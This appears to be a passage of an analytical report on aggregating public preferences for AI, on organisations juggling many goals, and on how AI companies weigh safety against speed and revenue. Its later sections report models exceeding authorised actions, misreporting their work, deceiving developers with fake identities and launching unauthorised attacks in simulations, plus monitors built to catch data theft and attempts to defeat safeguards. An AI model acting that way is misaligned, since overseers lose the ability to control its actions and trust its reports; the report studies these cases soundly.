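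In a second test, on answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the ratio was 1.07 with groups and 1.36 without, though a language model supplied the ratings. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups partly using a reserved sample of the data, which may have favoured their method. Groups are useful only if membership predicts what people want, so sorting the 100 users by age would help little if experts come in all ages.

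### Letting the public write the rules

Developers can also ask people to agree on principles instead of voting on individual answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the 1,127 proposals to 275 by removing duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements.

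The team sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other agree, the score is 0.18, even if the first group is much larger. The team added statements from the highest score down until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% agreement in both groups.

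Anthropic then trained two models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers against written principles. One model used the public's principles and the other used Anthropic's, with everything else kept the same.

| | Public principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (%) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School maths (%) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

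About half of the ideas in the two lists of principles overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability, but it was two to three points less representative of Americans' political opinions across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People may not want a chatbot to share their politics, so a model can follow those principles without reflecting the public's political opinions.

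A second rating, for harm, differed by 22 points, which is barely significant. The paper calls this rating harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another, so it's unclear which model did better. The team also didn't directly test whether either model followed its principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects each of the two groups from the other, but a minority making up 5% of one group would hardly affect any statement's score.

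### How consultation goes wrong

**Unrepresentative panels** can result from sensible decisions. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never come across generative AI because such participants had produced poor data in pilot runs. But an assistant can affect people who have never heard of it. The survey company's tools also didn't let the team balance the sample by race.

Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under many rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is true when training follows the Borda count. In the example with three styles, B wins if everyone is honest. If the sixty experts pretend to prefer the rambling style C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Asking people how strongly they feel doesn't solve this, because each expert could claim to gain 4 points from A instead of 1, which would give A the higher total.

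A vague compromise can hide a disagreement without settling it. Under the scoring rule that Huang and colleagues used, a proposal for style A would score zero if all the experts and none of the other users supported it. A proposal for style B would also score zero if the support were reversed. A principle that both groups could accept might survive. One of the public's principles favours the response that is "most easily understandable, and that gives clear and concise answers". Both groups could vote for that, but the model would still have to choose between brevity and plain language. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025) cites research which found that specific principles steer the details of behaviour better than general ones.

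**Consultation without power** leaves the decision with the developer. In 2025 OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and gave reasons (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). A model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

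Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Participants influenced the outcome but had no vote on it, and OpenAI, which had chosen the prompts, didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

OpenAI defends keeping the decision to itself. Participants judged individual answers, so they had little reason to consider that a permissive rule could let someone manipulate people on a mass scale. They also judged each behaviour separately. Someone could approve of erotica, for example, without weighing it against children's safety. OpenAI calls the project an early experiment, acknowledges that relying heavily on automation may weaken the project's legitimacy, and has published the data.

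Those are good reasons for a safety veto, but they don't justify giving the company the last word on matters of taste or politics. OpenAI could keep the veto and still give participants some power by promising to adopt any change that wins enough support in every group, unless it publishes a safety reason for refusing.

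## Organisations that set many targets at once

Many managers give their staff a long list of targets. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, cite a 2002 finding that firms commonly had fifty to sixty top-level measures, covering finances, customers, internal processes and renewal.

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, And The Corporate Objective Function*, the economist Michael Jensen (2001) took the view that such lists could not guide anyone. In a passage that Ethiraj and Levinthal quote, he argued that nobody can maximise two things at once unless one always rises with the other, as revenue in dollars rises with revenue in cents. Managers told to maximise current profit, market share and future growth have no reasoned way to choose when an action raises one and lowers another, and Jensen predicted "confusion and a lack of purpose".

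Jensen mainly criticised stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the firm, including employees, customers and neighbours as well as owners. Jensen made the same objection to the *balanced scorecard*, a management tool that Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992. Because financial accounts record past performance, the scorecard adds measures of customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. The 2002 version of *Value Maximization* objects that a scorecard can easily have two dozen measures but no information on how to trade them off, and so "gives no score". If one division has higher profits and another has happier customers, the scorecard doesn't show which did better.

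Jensen wanted the firm to maximise its long-run value, and each division to have its own single score that fits the firm's strategy. For lower levels, that score would generally be something other than value.

### The stakeholder reply

Stakeholder theorists can accept that managers need a way to make trade-offs and still reject the one Jensen chose. Suppose that closing a plant would add $1 million to the firm's value and cost its workers $10 million. If the firm's value is the only criterion, the plant closes. The decision is easy because the criterion ignores the workers' much larger loss. A single score could also count that loss, but someone would have to choose a rule for combining it with the firm's value, which is difficult.

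The logic also has a gap, because a manager can pursue two objectives by maximising one and setting a limit on the other, even though nobody can maximise both at once.

In what he called "enlightened value maximization", Jensen argued that managers should use much of the stakeholder theorists' analysis, because a firm that mistreats its customers or staff will usually lose value in the long run. When interests conflict, managers should choose whatever adds most to long-run value. Jensen also granted that scorecards can help managers understand what drives value, though not that they should determine anyone's pay.

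Jensen also makes a concession that matters more for AI. In a passage in the textbook chapter *Resolving the Conflict*, he says that following the value criterion will make society as well off as it can be, apart from externalities and monopoly power. An externality is a harm to people outside a transaction, such as pollution. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients are harmed, but the developer's value may hardly change. So Jensen's argument gives no assurance that maximising a company's value is good for anyone else in the cases that worry people most about AI.

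Long-run value also gives little guidance in most daily decisions. Ethiraj and Levinthal give the examples of a salesperson deciding whether to call a stranger and a chemist deciding whether to make a variant of a molecule. Neither can work out how the choice will affect the firm's future cash flow. Firms therefore set intermediate targets, such as the number of calls or patents, and hope that these add up to value. Even a firm that follows Jensen's advice at the top ends up with many proxies at lower levels.

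Firms then often tie pay to the proxies. Kaplan and Norton cautioned against basing pay on the scorecard, but a 1998 review that Ethiraj and Levinthal cite suggests that more than 70% of adopters did so.

### Paying for the work that is easy to measure

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. Imperfect measures distort people's effort, even if everyone wants the same result. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalised this with a model of a worker who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

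This simplified example uses invented numbers. An engineer at an AI company builds features and looks for safety problems, and the company can count only the features. With no bonus, the engineer spends four hours a day on each, out of interest and professional pride. The company then pays a bonus for features, and each increase in it makes the engineer work an hour longer and also move an hour from safety to features. Suppose the value of a day's work is the hours on features multiplied by the hours on safety, because neither is worth much without the other.

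| Bonus for features | Hours on features | Hours on safety | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Small | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Large | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Very large | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The number of features keeps rising down the table, so a manager who saw only that column would keep raising the bonus. A small bonus is best because it gets more work out of the engineer without taking much from safety. (The table ignores what the bonus costs, which the company could offset with a lower fixed salary.)

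If the engineer instead kept working eight hours and moved two of them to features at each step, the values would be 16, 12 and 0, and the company would do best to pay no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom reached this conclusion for cases where goals are weakly related and some are much harder to measure than others. An employer who wants both kinds of work may then do better with a plain salary than with pay for performance.

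The problem largely disappears if effort on the measured task also helps the other one, but an employer can't assume that it does. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite research that found weak and inconsistent correlations between widely used measures of hospital quality.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing the work so that one person does the measurable tasks for high performance pay and another does the rest for a steady salary. An AI company could pay its sales staff on commission and its safety testers a salary.

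Ethiraj and Levinthal object that this assumes each action affects only one goal. A teacher who encourages more class discussion helps students think for themselves but may lose the thread of the lesson, and no reorganisation can assign those two effects to different people. The same is true of an engineer who chooses the training data for a language model, since the choice can affect the model's usefulness, safety and fairness at once.

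### How eight goals can stop all progress

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated a firm in which every decision affects every goal. They removed conflicts of interest, so everyone in the firm wants the same things.

The firm makes 24 decisions, each with two options. Every option has a random score between 0 and 1 on each goal, and the firm's performance on a goal is the average score of the options it has chosen. The firm starts with random choices, so its performance on each goal starts at about 0.5. In each period, it considers switching one decision to the other option and does so only if performance doesn't fall on any goal. Each run lasts 250 periods, and the results are averages over 250 runs.

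With one goal, performance reached about 0.66. With two goals it reached only about 0.58, and with eight it didn't improve at all.

When the decisions are independent of each other, a short calculation gives the same results. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. With one goal, the other option is better half the time, so the average gain is ½ × ⅓, or about 0.17. With two goals, the other option is better on both only a quarter of the time, so the gain on each goal is half as large. Every additional goal halves it again. With G goals, performance ends at

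0.5 + 1 / (3 × 2^G)

The table compares this with a firm whose managers can add up the effects on all the goals and switch whenever the total improves.

| Goals | Decisions switched under the veto (of 24) | Performance under the veto | Performance if managers add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

With eight goals, about nine out of ten such firms would never change a decision. Managers who add up the effects also do worse as the number of goals grows, because few options are good for every goal. But with eight goals they still achieve about a third of the gain of a firm with one goal, while firms under the veto gain almost nothing. Conflict between the goals therefore accounts for about two thirds of the loss, and the veto for the remaining third.

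Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that their results depend on the assumption that managers can't trade goals off against each other. They defend it with research showing that people keep separate mental budgets for things like food, clothes and entertainment, although a dollar is worth the same in each. If people can't combine amounts of money, they are unlikely to be able to weigh customer satisfaction against cost.

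They also cite evidence that simple formulas often produce better judgements than experts do. This supports their view of people, but it also suggests a solution, since a firm can use a formula to do the adding up. The formula would need weights, which have their own problems, but poor weights may well be better than a complete halt.

The veto is also stricter than the theory behind it. Ethiraj and Levinthal take it from Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, in which people look for an option that is good enough on each of several requirements. A manager who satisfices could accept slightly higher costs for much better quality, as long as costs stayed within budget. The simulated firm rejects this trade even when its costs are far below budget, so it has much less freedom than it would with a limit on each goal.

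### One goal, a goal each, or goals in turn

The simulation also tested three ways to escape from the veto:

- **One goal:** the whole firm pursues a single goal, chosen at random, and ignores the rest.
- **A goal per department:** each of the firm's four departments pursues one goal, or two when there are eight.
- **Goals in turn:** the whole firm pursues one goal at a time and changes it every 63 periods with four goals, or every 32 with eight.

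In these tests, decisions affected each other, mostly within departments. All three strategies did better than pursuing every goal at once, measured by average performance on all the goals, including those the firm ignored. The three did about equally well with four goals, but with eight, dividing the goals among departments did best because only that strategy always had somebody working on each goal.

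An average can hide a big difference between strategies. If the 24 decisions are independent and there are four unrelated goals, the calculation above gives these results:

| Strategy | Goal 1 | Goals 2, 3 and 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goals, with a veto | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Goal 1 only | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| A goal per department | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The last two strategies have the same average, but pursuing only the first goal leaves the other three where they started. If one of those three is safety, it does slightly better under the veto, even though the veto has a lower average.

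The best strategy also depends on how the goals are related. Ethiraj and Levinthal found that pursuing one goal worked best when goals tend to rise together, since the others improved along with it. When goals tend to conflict, switching between goals from time to time worked better, because pursuing one hurts the others. A developer could therefore start by checking whether its metrics tend to rise together or conflict, as Tsoi and Dönmez did for pairs of training objectives.

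When the firm took its goals in turn, average performance dropped sharply at each change, because the firm gave up some of what it had achieved on the previous goal. With 32 periods per goal, it had too little time to achieve much before the next change. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that a complex organisation shouldn't change its goals often.

They give the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu, which makes earth-moving equipment, as a real example. Under its chief executive, Ryoichi Kawai, Komatsu concentrated on one goal for years at a time. It worked on quality in the early 1960s, costs from 1965 to 1970, and then international expansion. It returned to costs in the late 1970s and began widening its product range in the early 1980s. One company's history can't show that the sequence made the difference, though. Komatsu could also presumably cut costs after 1965 without letting quality fall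 back to its earlier level, whereas the simulated firm has no such protection for its earlier gains.

The results held when Ethiraj and Levinthal varied the number of decisions from 16 to 60, raised the number of goals to 16, or let the firm occasionally change a quarter of its decisions at once. Two of the remedies worked less well when one department's choices greatly affected another's results. Departments with different goals kept undoing each other's work, and a single goal for the whole firm helped less.

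Considering exactly one goal had no clear advantage over considering a few. When the firm had eight goals, average performance was only slightly lower when managers considered two, three or four of them than when they considered one, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### What happened in French factories

Firms seldom follow Jensen's advice, and for a long time there was little evidence on whether this hurt them. Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, used data on French manufacturers that covered each firm's results and its goals, which included cutting costs, increasing revenue and improving margins.

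Firms were more likely to improve on a metric such as market share when they had made it an explicit goal, but improvement became less likely as the number of other goals increased. This held for most but not all of the goals, and for both simple and complex firms. Boston College, where Sengul worked at the time, describes the sample as large and says that having other goals cancelled about half of the gain from setting a goal.

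That loss is serious, but far less severe than the standstill in the simulation with eight goals. Managers in real firms evidently make some trade-offs, or at least don't reject every change that would hurt one of their goals.

A firm may still do better with several goals than with one, even if it loses half the gain on each. Suppose a firm with a single goal improves by 10 points on its metric, while a firm with four goals improves by 5 points on each, or 20 points in total. Whether the second result is better depends on how much the firm values each metric, but a manager who looked only at the first goal would see a gain 5 points smaller and miss the gains on the other three.

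Obloj and Sengul also found a benefit that Jensen's argument doesn't predict. When a firm pursued two goals, such as efficiency and quality, its results on them moved together more closely. Sengul suggests in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* that having both goals leads firms to look for actions that serve both, such as a change in the production process that improves quality without reducing efficiency. A firm that cared only about efficiency would have no reason to prefer that change to one that made its products worse.

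This interpretation is plausible, but efficiency and quality could also be falling together. A closer link between them shows that the firm is sacrificing one for the other less often, not that either is higher than it would have been if the firm had concentrated on it.

The firms also chose their own goals, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. A firm might make cost-cutting a goal because it has already found savings, and a firm in trouble might adopt many goals because many things are going wrong. Either could produce some of the pattern in the data.

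Having many goals hurt some firms more than others, depending on how they were organised. According to Sengul, firms coped better if they paid for performance or if their staff often coordinated face to face, and worse if they relied on information technology for coordination. The finding about pay can be reconciled with Holmström and Milgrom's recommendation of weak incentives for people with several tasks. Their warning concerns work that nobody measures, and the French study could only follow goals that had a metric, so its results would not have shown whether performance pay drained effort from unmeasured work.

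### When managers share all the goals

Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation supports giving each department its own goal. In *Common purpose advantage*, Durand and Munro-Clark (2026) used a newer simulation to look for cases in which every manager should pursue all the goals.

When managers worked separately, dividing the goals was still better. That could change when they copied good practices from each other. A manager who improves a unit in small steps can get stuck, as in the earlier simulation. Copying another unit is a much bigger step and can improve results on every goal, but it helps little if all the units already work in much the same way.

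A summary from the Strategic Management Society gives the conditions. The firm needs enough managers, and their units have to start with moderately different strategies. It must have fewer than five goals, because comparing practices across more goals becomes too complex. Its environment also can't be too turbulent, because sharing practices makes the units more alike and leaves the firm with fewer approaches to fall back on after a severe shock.

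The calculation used for the veto suggests why the number of goals matters so much. Suppose a manager looks at ten other units, whose results are unrelated to the manager's own, and copies a practice only if it is better on every goal. With four goals, each practice has a 1 in 16 chance of being better on all of them, so there is a 48% chance that at least one of the ten will be. With eight goals, that chance falls to 4%.

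Simulations like these can show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on, but not how common it is. The exact limit of five goals may well depend on how Durand and Munro-Clark set up their model.

### From factories to AI laboratories

None of this research studied AI companies, and some of it applies to them better than the rest.

A training algorithm can trade goals off by adding up a dozen rewards at every step. Its developers may have chosen bad weights, but it won't stop because one reward fell slightly. The assumption that nobody can trade goals off fits the people in a launch meeting much better, because they have a page of test results, some up and some down, and usually no agreed formula for combining them.

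A rule that blocks a launch if any test result gets worse could therefore stop progress, just as the simulated veto does, and random variation in the results makes this more likely. Suppose a new model is truly better than the old one on all 20 of a company's tests, by one standard error of the comparison on each. It has an 84% chance of scoring higher on any one test but, if the errors are independent, only a 3% chance of scoring higher on all 20. If the company instead blocks a launch only when a score falls by more than two standard errors, the model has a 97% chance of passing.

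That tolerance would be too generous for the most dangerous failures, because a model that was really two standard errors worse on a test would pass it half the time. For a few critical tests, the company should collect enough data to make the standard error small, and then set a firm limit.

Dividing goals among departments is likely to work less well at an AI company than in the simulation. A manufacturer's sales and production departments can do much of their work separately, but teams that work on a model's helpfulness, safety and personality are all changing the same model. In the simulation, separate goals led to constant conflict when departments were strongly linked, as these teams are. A company that gives its teams separate goals therefore needs someone to test the combined model against all of those goals, or it risks another update like the sycophantic GPT-4o one.

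Holmström and Milgrom's argument probably carries over best, because in AI some results are so much easier to measure than others. A company knows its revenue to the cent and can get its score on a coding benchmark within hours, but it can't observe the accident that careful safety work prevented. If promotions and bonuses depend on benchmark scores, researchers have a reason to neglect that work, however sincerely they and their managers care about safety. French manufacturers had an easier task, since costs, revenue and margins all appear in a firm's accounts.

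The case for having every manager share every goal looks weaker for AI companies, because their field changes very fast and they usually have more than four objectives. Competition also pushes their teams towards the method that currently works best, which leaves fewer different approaches to learn from.

Sengul's advice, drawn from research on companies with both a commercial and a social purpose, may be a more useful guide. If one activity creates both kinds of value, the company should keep the two goals together. If the two kinds of value come from separate activities that need different skills, it should give each goal to a specialised unit. Training a model to handle medical questions makes it both more useful and less dangerous, so it makes sense for one team to be responsible for both. Guarding the model's parameters against theft takes different skills and has little to do with the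 quality of its answers, so a separate security team can do that work without having to hit a target for user growth.

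## Safety against speed and revenue in AI companies

Even if a security team has no growth target, the company it works for does. The leading AI companies promise to balance safety against speed and revenue, but speed and revenue are far easier to measure. A company may not learn that a model was unsafe until months after release, if it ever does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases a model every month and each release has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. The company then has a 78% chance of a year without one. If the risk per release were 0.5%, that chance would be 94%. A year without an accident is therefore weak evidence about which risk the company is running, although one is four times the other. Meanwhile, the managers who wanted to ship on time can cite twelve successful launches.

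A single launch decision has the same problem. The sales team can say that a month's delay will cost $50 million. If an accident would cost $10 billion, the expected cost of releasing now is $10 million at a 0.1% risk and $200 million at a 2% risk. Nobody can prove which risk estimate is right, so the company tends to give more weight to the $50 million, which everyone accepts. Safety staff do better if they can block a release without first proving how large the risk is.

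A fixed launch date can also shorten safety testing. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI staff had felt pressured to fit the safety tests for the original GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Companies use several safeguards to protect safety from pressure for speed and revenue, including written risk thresholds, reserved computing power, vetoes and special legal charters. The evidence on how well these work consists of case reports that became public. Companies like to announce releases they blocked, and unhappy employees sometimes describe warnings that managers ignored. Successes and failures that nobody publicised are missing, so the cases show how a safeguard can work or fail, but not how often each happens.

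### Written risk thresholds

A company can promise that if a model proves capable of something dangerous, it will stop work on that model until certain safeguards are in place. This promise is a constraint, and the company sets it before anyone knows how much money a particular delay will cost.

OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, the company found early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework obliged OpenAI to pause development at that point, and this was the first time it had paused any development over safety.

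The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August and that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

It is less clear that the threshold caused the pause. Shortly before it, there was a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that involved OpenAI's own systems but not Astra. OpenAI gives both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, while *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as following the attack. A threshold that works only after an embarrassing accident would be much less useful than one that works without one, and we can't tell from this case which kind OpenAI's was.

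OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and was selling GPT-6 Astra by the 11th. This didn't breach the framework, under which OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards but need not abandon the model, and OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are strong enough.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits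 the company to publishing regular risk reports.

Anthropic had made a smaller change earlier, in May 2025. About a week before announcing that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection, it narrowed the security requirements for that level so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A company that can edit its own limits can meet them by loosening them, and the temptation to do so is greatest just before a launch.

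### If a rival moves first

Some companies state in their safety frameworks that their limits depend on competitors. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause.

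A developer can make a sensible argument for dropping its safeguards after another developer has done so. Suppose the first unprotected release creates a 10% chance of a major attack, and a second raises it only to 11% because attackers already have most of what they need. The second developer can truthfully say that dropping its safeguards adds one percentage point of risk, and that keeping them would lose it customers.

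Every later developer can make the same argument. If ten of them each add a point, together they double the risk, and the least careful company has in effect set the standard for all. The clause also requires a company to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, when it would profit from finding them weak.

If rival AI companies agreed to slow down together, they could no longer use competition as an excuse for putting speed before safety. At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui adds that consensus may be hard to reach.

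### Reserving computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything near the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

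The promise was weak even as written, because a fifth of the compute a company has "secured so far" is a fixed amount. If the company's total compute later grows tenfold, the reserve falls to 2% of the total without breaking the promise. OpenAI also published no accounts of how its compute was used, so outsiders couldn't check whether it kept the promise.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These look for things like data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running the models) that it monitors. The 2023 figure was a share of a different quantity, so the match is a coincidence. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI requires the monitoring in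 all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools.

So the computing power for safety grows with the activity that creates the risk, and a manager who wants it back has to stop the run or break a rule. A reserve for a separate team has no such protection, because the rest of the company can carry on without it. Computing power used for monitoring could also have served customers. By September, Siddiqui reports, demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. But monitoring only catches bad behaviour. A company can run models without studying why they misbehave, so researchers who study this still have to compete for computing power, as Leike's team did.

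### A blocked release: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. It had designed the model to do more complex work without help, and expected to add it to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within what it was authorised to do and on telling users what work it had done. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* cites the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the tests found more deception in the model than in its predecessor.

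The improvement and the failure may well have the same source. A model that gives up less easily will also try harder to get around obstacles, including deliberate ones. OpenAI had run into this in the summer, when staff were trying out another model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. The company suspended access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and then restored access for some staff.

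Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes the September decision to delay the model as balancing persistence against unauthorised behaviour. In practice, OpenAI applied a limit on unauthorised behaviour. Under a weighted sum of the two, enough extra persistence could have offset the unauthorised behaviour, and the model would have shipped.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra became public the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Still, this was a fairly gentle test of a veto. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that same month. The company therefore gave up an upgrade, not its main product. It also kept the underlying model for use in later versions, which is why some reports call the decision a cancellation and others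 a delay. The later GPT-6.2 Astra did best in Gray Swan's cheating tests, so the extra time may have been useful.

On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and had created fake identities to deceive developers. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Either GPT-6.1 was even worse, or OpenAI had raised its safety standard for release since launching GPT-6. Outsiders can't tell which without the scores and the cut-off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said in November that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases, which fits the second explanation.

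### Who has to prove what

Whether a veto works also depends on what a company does when nobody is sure a model is safe to release. Testers had vague doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but OpenAI still released it.

OpenAI's monitoring rules now favour pausing when there is doubt. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also required Astra to pass an alignment test before internal use, according to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. A veto on public release would come too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company or from its research computers.

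*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day of the GPT-6.1 decision, goes further. OpenAI wants structured safety documents to be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which other safety-critical industries use to argue in full, from evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

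To show from its track record alone, with 95% confidence, that its risk per release is below 0.5%, the invented company from the start of this section would need about 600 launches in a row without an accident. At one launch a month, that would take 50 years. Companies replace their models every few months, so none will ever have a long enough record with one model, and a safety case has to rest on tests and an understanding of the model.

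### Charters that name a public benefit

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. The directors of such a company must balance the owners' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The statute assigns no weights to these, so Jensen's complaint about the balanced scorecard applies closely here: directors who put safety first and directors who put revenue first can both claim to have balanced these interests. Generally, only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock can sue over the balancing. This legal form therefore protects directors who want to give up profit for safety but does little to require them to do so.

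OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general goes beyond the statute by replacing balancing with a strict priority, at least formally. On safety and security matters, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the non-profit that controls the company can also halt a release.

Formal control has failed at OpenAI before. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit, which owed its duty to the mission, not to investors, dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. The board had complained about his candour, and a law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. The episode therefore didn't test a safety veto, but a board that can't dismiss a chief executive because the staff would follow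 him may find it just as hard to block a product that supports the value of their shares.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Employees can also leave. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

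OpenAI could point to the release it had just blocked, but that doesn't refute Robinson, because a company can stop one bad model and still make most of its decisions badly. The two resignations are some evidence, because both men had seen the work from inside, and someone who writes safety reports is well placed to compare the reports with what happened. They don't show what the many people who stayed believe.

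Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If they do, the public learns more and the companies find it harder to recruit. But a veto inside a company depends on people who are willing to use it, and the most willing would be the first to leave.

### Should the company decide at all?

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that the decision was left to OpenAI. Every company gains from having the best model on the market, and those that are behind have the most to gain from ignoring a safety problem. Jackson also points to OpenAI's record, including a case where its agents accessed Australian government medical data and the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. Jackson doubts some people's suspicion that shelving a "dangerous" model is just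 publicity, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

Moving the decision to a government helps only if the government doesn't have the same conflict. The US Minerals Management Service had to balance revenue against safety too. From 1982 it leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and also inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that investigated, concluded that the pursuit of revenue had crowded out safety oversight. Revenue was easy to count, and deeper drilling increased both revenue and the risk of accidents.

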